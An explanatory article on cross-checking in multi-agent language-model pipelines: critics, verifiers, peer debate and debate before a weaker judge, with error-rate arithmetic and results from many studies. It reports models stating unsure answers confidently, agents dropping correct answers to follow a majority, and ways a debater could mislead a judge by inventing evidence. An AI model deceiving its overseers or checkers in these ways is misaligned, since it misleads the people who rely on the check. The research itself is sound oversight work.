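# Can AI critics catch each other's hallucinations? Cross-checking in multi-agent pipelines

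## What a critic pipeline is and how to measure whether it works

In a critic pipeline, one language model writes an answer, and other models or software tools check it before anyone relies on it. People build these pipelines mainly because language models hallucinate, which means they present as fact something that is false or that their sources don't support, such as a court case that never took place or a drug dose that appears nowhere in the leaflet. Checking by hand is slow, so people are tempted to give the job to a second model, which is quick and cheap.

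*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, November 2026) reports that business leaders in the UK already use one AI system to fact-check another. The article draws on a survey by the research firm GWI, in which 81% of leaders called AI an everyday tool and 56% said they had relied on AI output for a major decision and later learned that the output was wrong or misleading. Leaders also reported delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%). These self-reported problems explain why leaders want a check, but they are not evidence that a second AI provides a good one. Developers also build the same arrangement into products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model in the company's coding agent, Codex, reviews certain commands before they run, although it looks for unsafe actions, not false statements.

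### Hallucinations and other errors

Whether a statement is a hallucination depends on what it has to agree with. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, distinguish factuality with respect to a given source, such as a document or an image, from factuality with respect to the world at large. If a model summarises a company's annual report and adds the chief executive's birthplace, which the report never mentions, the birthplace may be correct but the report doesn't support it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes the stricter view and counts any content without reliable supporting evidence as hallucination, even if it is a correct guess.

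A model that is good at checking text against a document may be a poor judge of facts when it has no document, and vice versa. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus was accurate on 62.1% of tasks that required it to stay within a supplied document, but on only 30.6% of factual questions answered from memory. OpenAI's o3 showed the opposite pattern, with 36.2% on the document tasks and 57.1% on the questions from memory. Both models are now old, but the distinction still matters when choosing a checker.

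In a reasoning error, by contrast, the model has its facts right but uses them incorrectly, through an arithmetic slip, an invalid step in a proof or a bug in a program. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models do simple things, reports 132 failures in carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

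A checker can catch that sort of mistake from the text alone. An invented fact is harder to catch because a fluent false sentence looks like a fluent true one, so the checker needs outside information. Much of the research on critics concerns wrong answers in mathematics and code, and good results there may not carry over to invented facts.

### One invented citation, from draft to final text

Suppose a student asks for a paragraph on shift work and sleep. The generator, the model that produces the answer, writes five sentences. The fourth states that nurses on night shifts sleep ninety minutes less than their colleagues on day shifts, and it cites "Harland and Voss, 2019". That article does not exist, although the names and year are plausible and the claim about nurses might be true.

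The paragraph then goes to a critic, a model that reports specific faults in another model's answer. A verifier only accepts or rejects the answer, with or without reasons. Many checkers first split the text into single claims. FActScore, one of the methods reviewed in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, does this and then counts how many of the claims a reliable source supports. Splitting helps because answers are rarely entirely wrong. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model described a photograph of a mural and covered all four facts that human annotators had marked as essential, but got the colour and position of the artist's signature wrong. A verdict on the whole answer would reject a good description because of the signature.

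A critic with access to a library catalogue can search for Harland and Voss, find nothing and report that the reference appears not to exist. A critic working from memory may judge the citation as plausible as the generator did and let it pass. The critic may also report that the second sentence, which is correct, overstates the evidence. Reporting faults that do not exist or do not matter is called over-critique.

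The complaints then go to the reconciliation step, the rule or model that turns several verdicts into one decision or revision. It might delete the fourth sentence, or remove only the reference, which looks tidy but leaves the claim unsupported. It might also send the paragraph back to the generator, which then has to find a replacement using the same memory that supplied Harland and Voss. In some pipelines, a judge makes this decision. The judge is a model or person who reads both the answer and the criticism. Other pipelines have no separate critic and rely on peer debate, in which several models answer, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds.

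The student sees only the final output, usually with no sign of any dispute. If the reader is another AI agent, an uncaught claim enters that agent's input and can spread further with each step.

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references to accompany each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search, and looked for every reference in four online catalogues. At low reasoning effort, meaning that the model did little work before answering, 78.3% of its references closely matched a real record and 12.4% had no acceptable match. At high effort, 84.8% closely matched and 6.8% had no acceptable match. The rest were doubtful. A missing match does not prove that the model invented the work, because catalogues have gaps.

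A reference to a real article can also be faulty. Mobini and colleagues point out that it can give the wrong authors or year, or be accurate but irrelevant to the topic. A catalogue search exposes nonexistent works and many wrong details, but a person or a model has to read the article to check whether it supports the sentence citing it.

### Why a second look can help, and when it cannot

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Writing a literature review takes days, while looking up one reference takes seconds. When checking is easier, a checker can find the generator's mistakes even if it is no more capable than the generator.

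Checking loses its advantage over generating when the checker has to solve the same problem again. A second model that must decide from memory whether Harland and Voss published an article in 2019 has to recall the research on shift work, which is where the generator failed. The experiment on GPT-5.5 hints that a model gains little by checking its own references without outside information. At high effort, the summaries of its reasoning more often described checking authors, titles and whether a work existed. Extra effort helped by about 6.5 percentage points overall, but the described checks do not obviously account for the gain. Within each effort level, papers whose summaries described more of this checking did not consistently have more real references. This evidence is only correlational, and the summaries omit much of the model's reasoning.

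The same difficulty is more acute in mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave three GPT models 200 randomly sampled conjectures, and the models proposed resolutions for 125. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each proposal. The paper warns that solver and reviewer may share mathematical errors, and that the share of proposals that passed review should not be read as the share of problems solved. The new instance has not seen the proposal being written, but it has the same training as the solver and may well accept the same flawed argument.

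Asking a model the same question several times can partly get around this. A method called SelfCheckGPT compares the answers, assuming that known facts will stay fairly constant while invented details vary. It misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

The underlying problem is error correlation, the degree to which two models fail on the same items beyond what chance predicts. One response is to use a checker from another model family, which has a different developer or base model and so shares less training data or design with the generator. Another is to use an isolated checker, which does not see the generator's answer or reasoning and so cannot be influenced by them. A pipeline can also replace the second model's judgment with a mechanical check, whose verdict comes from running a tool such as a database lookup.

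### False acceptance, false rejection and verifier gain

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong answer and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Some papers use "false positive" to mean a false acceptance, and others use it to mean a false rejection.

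Neither rate says by itself whether the pipeline is better off with the checker. For that there is verifier gain, which Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced for pipelines that keep asking the generator for new answers until the verifier accepts one:

gain = precision among accepted answers − generator accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Generator accuracy is the share of all generated answers that are correct before any checking.

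If a checker with 40% false acceptance and 10% false rejection reviews 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, it accepts 720 of the 800 true claims and 80 of the 200 false ones. Accuracy rises from 80% among all the claims to 90% among the 800 accepted, a gain of 10 percentage points. The checker also rejects 200 claims, 80 of which are true, so 40% of its rejections are wrong.

Now give the same checker a better generator, with only 20 false claims in 1,000.

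| | 200 false claims | 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 720 | 882 |
| False claims accepted | 80 | 8 |
| True claims rejected (wrong alarms) | 80 | 98 |
| False claims rejected (right alarms) | 120 | 12 |
| Accuracy without checking | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy among accepted claims | 90% | 99.1% |
| Verifier gain | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| Share of alarms that are wrong | 40% | 89% |

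The checker's two error rates are the same in both columns, but 98 of its 110 alarms are now wrong because there are many more true claims for it to flag by mistake.

If *p* is the generator's accuracy, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, precision among accepted answers is *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*). When the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, this exceeds *p* exactly when 1 − *r* is larger than *a*, meaning the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. A checker that accepts both at the same rate, such as by coin toss, has zero gain however strict it is.

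Gain should be reported with the false rejection rate, because gain doesn't measure how many true claims a checker rejects. A checker that accepted only eight of the 1,000 claims, all of them true, would raise accuracy from 80% to 100%, but it would be useless to anyone who needed the other 792 true claims.

Measured checkers perform much like the invented one. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI judge with human annotators on answers to questions about images. The judge missed 21.7% of the cases that humans had marked as containing a contradiction and flagged 17.7% of the clean ones, and 36.6% of its flags were wrong. These rates imply that about 72% of the cases were clean to begin with, compared with 90.7% of those the judge accepted, a gain of roughly 19 points. The judge was useful, but it also had a list of relevant facts that people had written for each question, which few pipelines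 have.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a harder setting, in which a verifier looked for claims that the retrieved documents did not support. The verifier found 85.8% of them, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged and sent for repair were unsupported.

### Current hallucination rates

A model's hallucination rate depends on how it is measured. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is unusual because it divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model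 that small is unlikely to know much, so it presumably gets a low rate by declining many questions.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, answers the most questions correctly, 79% at its highest setting. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so about 12% of its responses are wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it does not get right, so its hallucination rate on this definition is high even though it leads the overall ranking. The share of false answers among those the model gives is more relevant to a pipeline. Leaving partial answers aside, this is 12 in 91, or about 13%, on questions harder than most everyday ones.

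Developers' reports on their new models suggest progress in some areas but not all. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and found substantially fewer errors than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI expects much lower error rates in normal use. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, and a checker that treats confidence as a sign of truth would accept those answers.

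Invented references like Harland and Voss have become rarer. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study that ran the prompts from older papers on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited works that do not exist.

Lower error rates are good for readers, but they make a critic's alarms less reliable. At Claude Fable 5.2's 13% of false answers, slightly more than half of the alarms from the checker in the worked example would be wrong. At 2%, nearly nine out of ten would be. People who meet that many false alarms stop reading them, and a pipeline that revises automatically will mostly rewrite true sentences, risking a new error each time. Catching more of the false claims barely helps, because there are only 20 to catch in every 1,000. If the checker still found 12 of them, its false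 rejection rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% for half of its alarms to be right.

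## Models that debate and revise their answers

In peer debate, a model that sees other models' answers may switch from a wrong answer to a better one, or from a right answer to a worse one. The value of debate depends largely on which happens more often.

### How a debate runs

Many later studies follow the procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It needs only several copies of one language model, which researchers call agents, and a program that passes text between them:

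1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The program pastes the other agents' answers into a new prompt and asks each agent for an updated answer that uses them as advice.
3. The agents answer again, and the program repeats step 2 with the new answers for a fixed number of rounds.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common answer usually wins.

The wording of the prompt in step 2 affects the final answers. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The prompt in *When Debate Helps* (2026) tells each agent to verify its peers' answers before giving a new one.

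In one of the 2023 examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent made a reasoning error rather than inventing a fact. It set up the sum wrongly and guessed a total of 225 gems. The second agent found the right total, 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but kept part of its old mistake and got 560. It reached 595 only after another exchange.

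The experiments mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Compared with a single answer, debate raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic, from 77.0% to 85.0% on school mathematics, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.

A further test, on biographies of 524 computer scientists, comes closest to measuring hallucination. The score rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. ChatGPT compared each biography with a list of known facts and marked it down for contradicting them. Invented details that the list didn't cover, such as a made-up prize, didn't lower the score. Du and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

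They also noticed that the agents tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and that these facts often dropped out of the final text. When all the agents agreed on a fact, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change its answer. If three agents write the paragraph on shift work and each invents a different reference, their disagreement may get all three removed. But if training has caused every copy of the model to generate the same false reference to Harland and Voss, the agents will confirm it to each other.

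### Debate compared with a plain vote

Three agents that each answer three times produce nine answers. Measuring what their discussion contributes requires a comparison with nine answers produced without it. The standard comparison is self-consistency, which samples one model nine times and takes the most common answer.

Voting alone can improve accuracy a good deal. If a model is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three answers is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote over nine is right about 73% of the time. In practice, errors tend to coincide, so the gain is smaller.

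The 2023 experiments included voting only on the reasoning tasks, where it scored 69.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on school mathematics, both lower than debate. Voting was left out of the factual tasks on the grounds that the answers were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but MMLU answers are single letters, so they could have been put to a vote.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with immediate voting on seven tests, mostly of reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge. Five agents answered each question, and the researchers either took a vote immediately or let the agents debate first. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, single answers averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and the immediate vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The immediate vote also required less computation, because it used only the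 five answers that start every debate.

Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic. Voting got 99% of the sums right, while the same agents got 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. On the other six tests, voting and two rounds of debate both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting was still about two points ahead of debate with arithmetic excluded.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports the largest comparison at a matched number of answers, covering 23 open models. The study used small models because debate can do little to improve a model that already gets nearly everything right.

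| Test | One answer | Debate, 3 agents × 3 rounds | Vote or pool of 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Biographies | 54.6% | 55.6% | 64.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the mathematics and multiple-choice tests wherever there was room for improvement. It did not beat nine separate answers, even though it used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The extra tokens came from agents rereading each other's text. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat.

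The biographies are the only row that tests for invented facts. Three judge models labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the score is the share of verifiable claims that were supported. Here too, an invented claim doesn't lower the score if the reference article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Debate raised the score by one point. The nine separate biographies scored much higher, but the researchers had to pool them because biographies have no final answer to vote on. The size of that gap therefore deserves less weight than the gaps in the other rows.

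Some older results may have made debate look worse than it is. A debate transcript grows with every round, and when it reaches the serving software's length limit, the agents return empty answers, which count as wrong. Debate scored 1.8 points below voting before Ferreira and colleagues corrected for this, and the difference was 0.06 points afterwards.

Two other studies of open models found similar results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average with the same compute limit, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that revised their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. On difficult exam questions, isolated Qwen agents scored 66.7%, compared with 60.7% for debate, and used about a third as many tokens. On difficult school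 mathematics, Ministral scored 48.3% in isolation, 24.7% with a single attempt and 20.7% in debate.

Debate also leaves agents less room to reason when reading and reasoning share one token allowance. If an agent has 4,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each peer's message takes 500, an agent in a group of five has 1,800 left for its own reasoning. In a group of eight, it has 300. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) turned this trade-off into a formula for the best group size and compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five open models and four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%.

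Most of the difference appeared when the allowance was tight, and it nearly vanished when the allowance was large. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues that found the opposite ranking when each agent had its own allowance. The main argument against debate is therefore that it uses more resources to reach a similar result.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

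Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an agent's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After reading its peers, the agent adds one unit of weight for every answer it saw, its own included. If *a* is its weight on the correct answer, *A* its total weight, *n* the number of answers it reads and *c* the number of those that are correct, its new probability of being right is:

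new probability = (*a* + *c*) / (*A* + *n*)

If five identical agents each put a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of their five answers will be correct, and adding the five answers to each agent's weights gives (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), or 0.6 again. If four are correct, every agent moves up to 0.7, and if only two are, every agent moves down to 0.5. An individual debate can raise or lower this probability, but its expected value doesn't change, a property that makes the process a martingale.

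The result depends on what the model assumes:

- Agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so a sound proof adds as much weight as a blunder.
- An agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. This holds when identical agents all see each other's answers, but it generally fails when a weak model debates a strong one. The paper has a version for mixed groups, which tracks a collective measure instead of each agent's belief.
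- The possible answers form a fixed list, as in a multiple-choice test. For free text, the paper suggests grouping answers by meaning.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. People who expect debate to work expect good arguments to persuade more often than bad ones. The model assumes they don't, so it can't prove that debate is useless. It describes what happens if good arguments have no advantage, and experiments have to show whether real AI models behave that way. In the experiments for *Debate or Vote*, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

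In the study of 23 models, the rates at which agents changed their answers fit the prediction less well. Counting each agent on each problem as one case, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. The agents improved on balance, yet the final result was no better than a vote. This may be because they were following the majority. When the majority is usually right, an agent that copies it will correct more answers than it spoils, but a vote before the discussion would have produced the same result.

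These rates also depend on how many first answers were right. If 80% were, which is roughly the average for a single model in that study, debate made about 5% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 38% of the wrong ones. It is far from certain that a better model would have the same rates, but if it did, debate would start to lower the agents' accuracy once about 88% of their first answers were right. As with the critic's alarms in the previous section, a better generator produces more right answers that could be made wrong and fewer errors to correct.

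### Correct answers that give way

In other experiments, debate lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten combinations of three agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Each group voted, debated for two rounds and voted again. On common-sense questions, the second vote was less accurate in all ten combinations. Across those questions, MMLU and school mathematics, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, although some of the drops were too small to mean much.

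Agents also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling agents they would receive a payoff only for correct answers. The instruction didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

Weaker models caused much of the loss in accuracy, even when they were in the minority. A group of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on MMLU after debating. One Llama with two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the 34.0% that Mistral scored alone. Two copies of GPT-4o mini with one Mistral lost only two points, from 82.8% to 80.8%.

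Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, measured the majority's influence more directly, using logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. An agent that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up correct in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

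A group of debating models rarely rejects a correct answer that most of its members already hold, but it often accepts a wrong answer that most of them hold. Changes that overturned a wrong majority were rare but contributed most to final accuracy, especially in the larger puzzles.

The group nevertheless solved many more of these puzzles after debate. With four characters, the share solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3%, and with eight characters, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Part of the improvement probably came from working through the characters one by one, which is a good way to solve such a puzzle even without other agents. The agents also did far more reasoning than in their first attempt, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke ties. Wu and colleagues did not compare the result with a vote using the same amount of computation, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement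 came from debate and how much from longer reasoning.

Their results do show how much the choice of models matters. The accuracy of the first answers was the strongest predictor of success, while a second full pass through the debate made no significant difference. Three different strong models did slightly better than three copies of one strong model. Teams of weak models still performed poorly under all the debate rules.

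### Agreement that depends on tone

If agents follow majorities so readily, an agent's agreement may be weak evidence that an answer is correct. Qian (2026) examined this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, using 50 opinion questions about politics and society. Models in committees of two or three each chose an answer independently, then replied to each other. At every turn, the model received an instruction to be friendly (look for common ground), neutral or hostile (test the other's position), and it reported how far it agreed with the argument it was answering. Some committees consisted of copies of one model, some of related models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series and some of models from different families.

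Under friendly instructions, models labeled 70.7–96.3% of their replies as strong agreement, depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, they did so for 9.5–19.3%. A separate judge model, which was given neither the labels nor the instructions, assigned replies the same level of agreement as their labels in 81.8–92.2% of cases.

The models rarely changed their own choices. A model's first and last answers chose the same option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, and in two-member committees, models switched options in about 4–5% of turns. But Qwen3.8-27B became less sure of its reasons after a peer pushed back. In 46 of 55 such cases, it kept its choice, but its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from complete agreement to "mostly agree".

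Opinion questions have no correct answers, so this study cannot show whether debate improves accuracy, and Qian does not claim that it does. It also cannot show whether the models had good reason to keep their answers. But a single instruction about tone can change the level of expressed agreement severalfold, which is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign that an answer has passed a check. A lively argument in the transcript also doesn't mean that any model has reconsidered its answer.

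The models in this study held their positions far more firmly than those in the earlier experiments. This may be because they are newer or because they were answering questions on which no peer could prove them wrong, but the study does not show which.

### Where debate can beat a vote

A vote can only choose among answers that agents have already given. In some of the 2023 examples, every agent began with a wrong answer, but the group still reached the right one because the agents found mistakes in each other's reasoning. In principle, debate has this advantage over voting on any problem that models can solve in parts.

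Debate can also help when a strong model is outnumbered. In a vote, its answer counts as one of three, but in a discussion it can change the others' answers. A group of one GPT-4o mini and two copies of Llama improved from 88.4% to 92.8% on school mathematics after debating, and a group of GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU. But debate doesn't help reliably. A group of one GPT-4o mini and two copies of Mistral fell from 65.8% to 58.8% on MMLU. Debating also used two more rounds of computation than voting in every case.

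At a matched number of answers, Ferreira and colleagues found only one arrangement in which debate was significantly better than voting. In that arrangement, teams of five agents drawn from four different models, with the weakest model included twice, scored 2.8 points higher on MMLU than a vote among fifteen answers from the same models. Averaged over all four automatically scored tests, the advantage was 0.6 points, which could be chance. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than the matching vote. Debate between different models overturned more wrong majorities than debate between copies of one model (63.7% against 42.9%), but a plain vote among the different models provided at least as much of the benefit.

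Changing which messages the agents see looks more promising. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a filter model that passes on the answers that differ most from each other and from the majority. This removes repetitions of the majority view and makes a lone dissenter easier to notice. Each agent also sees the result of the last vote and a score for how uncertain each answer was. With four small open models, this version beat voting by 1.1 to 5.9 points on average over six tests, mostly of reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge. The filter adds a model call and the agents answer again after it, so a buyer would want to compare it with a larger vote that costs the same.

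Choi and colleagues tried simpler rules. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority, and in another, the agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. After five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, these rules raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8%. Both are below the 76.9% from voting on the initial answers.

Another test prevented agents from changing an answer once it was correct, a rule that is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Accuracy rose to 82.9%, well above that of the vote. The agents had often produced the correct answer at some point in the debate but could not identify it as correct.

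## One critic reporting to a judge

Debating agents often produce the right answer without recognising it. In judge-mediated debate, a separate judge decides whether to accept an answer. A generator first writes the answer, which then stays fixed, and a critic tells the judge whether it agrees and why. There is no vote, and the generator can't be talked out of a correct answer, as agents in peer debate often are. However, the critic can still persuade the judge to reject a correct answer, and the judge may be a weaker model than the other two. The method therefore depends on whether a judge that couldn't have solved the problem can tell sound criticism from bad.

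### From hidden evidence to visible answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate before a judge as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the hope is that both debaters then do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

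*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong results with language models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo were given a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

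Hiding the story helped debate because the unaided judges were mostly guessing, so almost any true information from the story improved their choices. The debaters also had a tool that marked quotations matching the story exactly, and the judge had instructions to trust only those. A debater on the wrong side could pick a misleading passage but couldn't invent one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this tool, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right. A model judge that read the story scored 92.5%, so passing on evidence probably explains much of debate's benefit.

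Some pipelines have the same imbalance. If a critic searches a catalogue for Harland and Voss and finds nothing, that gives the judge new information, provided the judge sees the search result itself and not just the critic's account of it. Without such evidence, the critic can only offer arguments.

Kenton and colleagues tested that harder case. In six of their nine question sets, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. With two judges moderately weaker than the debaters, debate was only slightly better than letting the judge answer alone, or no better. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did a judge that was the same model as the debaters. Reducing the debate from three turns to one made no significant difference.

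They also compared two setups in which a model argued for its own answer. When the model argued alone, the judge usually agreed, whether or not the model was right. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge noticed wrong answers much more often but was slightly less accurate when the first model was right.

In that experiment, the opponent had to disagree even with a correct answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models may change sides. They used expert-level questions where two models disagreed and at least one was right. When both models had to defend their first answers, a weaker judge was right 49.2% of the time. When the models looked for the exact point of dispute and could adopt each other's answers, the judge was right 62.1% of the time. With this second method, the models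 often settle the answer before the judge decides, because a weak judge nearly always accepts an answer they agree on, even a wrong one. Letting models change sides therefore helps only if they usually change in the right direction.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a critic that was free to agree, with a judge that could see the whole problem. It used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as right if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the correct grid. The errors were therefore faulty programs and wrong puzzle solutions rather than invented facts.

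Each trial had four steps:

1. The generator, which the paper calls the proposer, wrote a solution.
2. The critic, a copy of the same model, read it and declared that it agreed or disagreed, with reasons.
3. Both gave two rounds of speeches. Neither could change sides or see the other's speech from the same round.
4. A smaller or older model from the same developer judged whether the solution was correct.

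In the main baseline, called consultancy, the generator wrote a solution and then argued for it without a critic. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

The study scored judges by macro-F1 because most solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a respectable accuracy. The score first rates how well the judge identifies correct answers:

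F1 for correct answers = 2 × correct accepted / (2 × correct accepted + wrong accepted + correct rejected)

F1 for wrong answers uses "wrong rejected" instead of "correct accepted", and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The checker from the first section accepted 720 of 800 true claims and rejected 120 of 200 false ones. Its F1 is 0.90 on true claims and 0.60 on false ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. A checker that accepted all 1,000 claims would be right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

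In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on competition mathematics:

| Generator and critic / judge | Task | Solution alone | Generator argues alone | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
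| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

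In the original five pairings, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows and made no measurable difference in the next two. The study was too small to rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points in those two.

Elasky and colleagues count five successes among the eight pairings, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But that judge scored 0.750 from the solution alone and 0.746 after a full debate. The generator's arguments had lowered its score, and the critic only roughly restored it. The judge reading the solution alone is the better baseline for deciding whether to add a critic, and the critic clearly improved on it in four of the eight pairings.

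In the three successful pairings of the original study, most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. Wrongly accepted solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, but this is a share of all solutions. As a share of the wrong solutions alone, the fall is much larger. The following approximate rates come from the study's published error counts:

| Pairing | False acceptance, generator alone → with critic | False rejection, generator alone → with critic | Verifier gain, generator alone → with critic |
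|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, code | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 8 → 15 points |
| Gemini, logic | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 15 → 26 points |
| Opus, logic | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 7 → 16 points |

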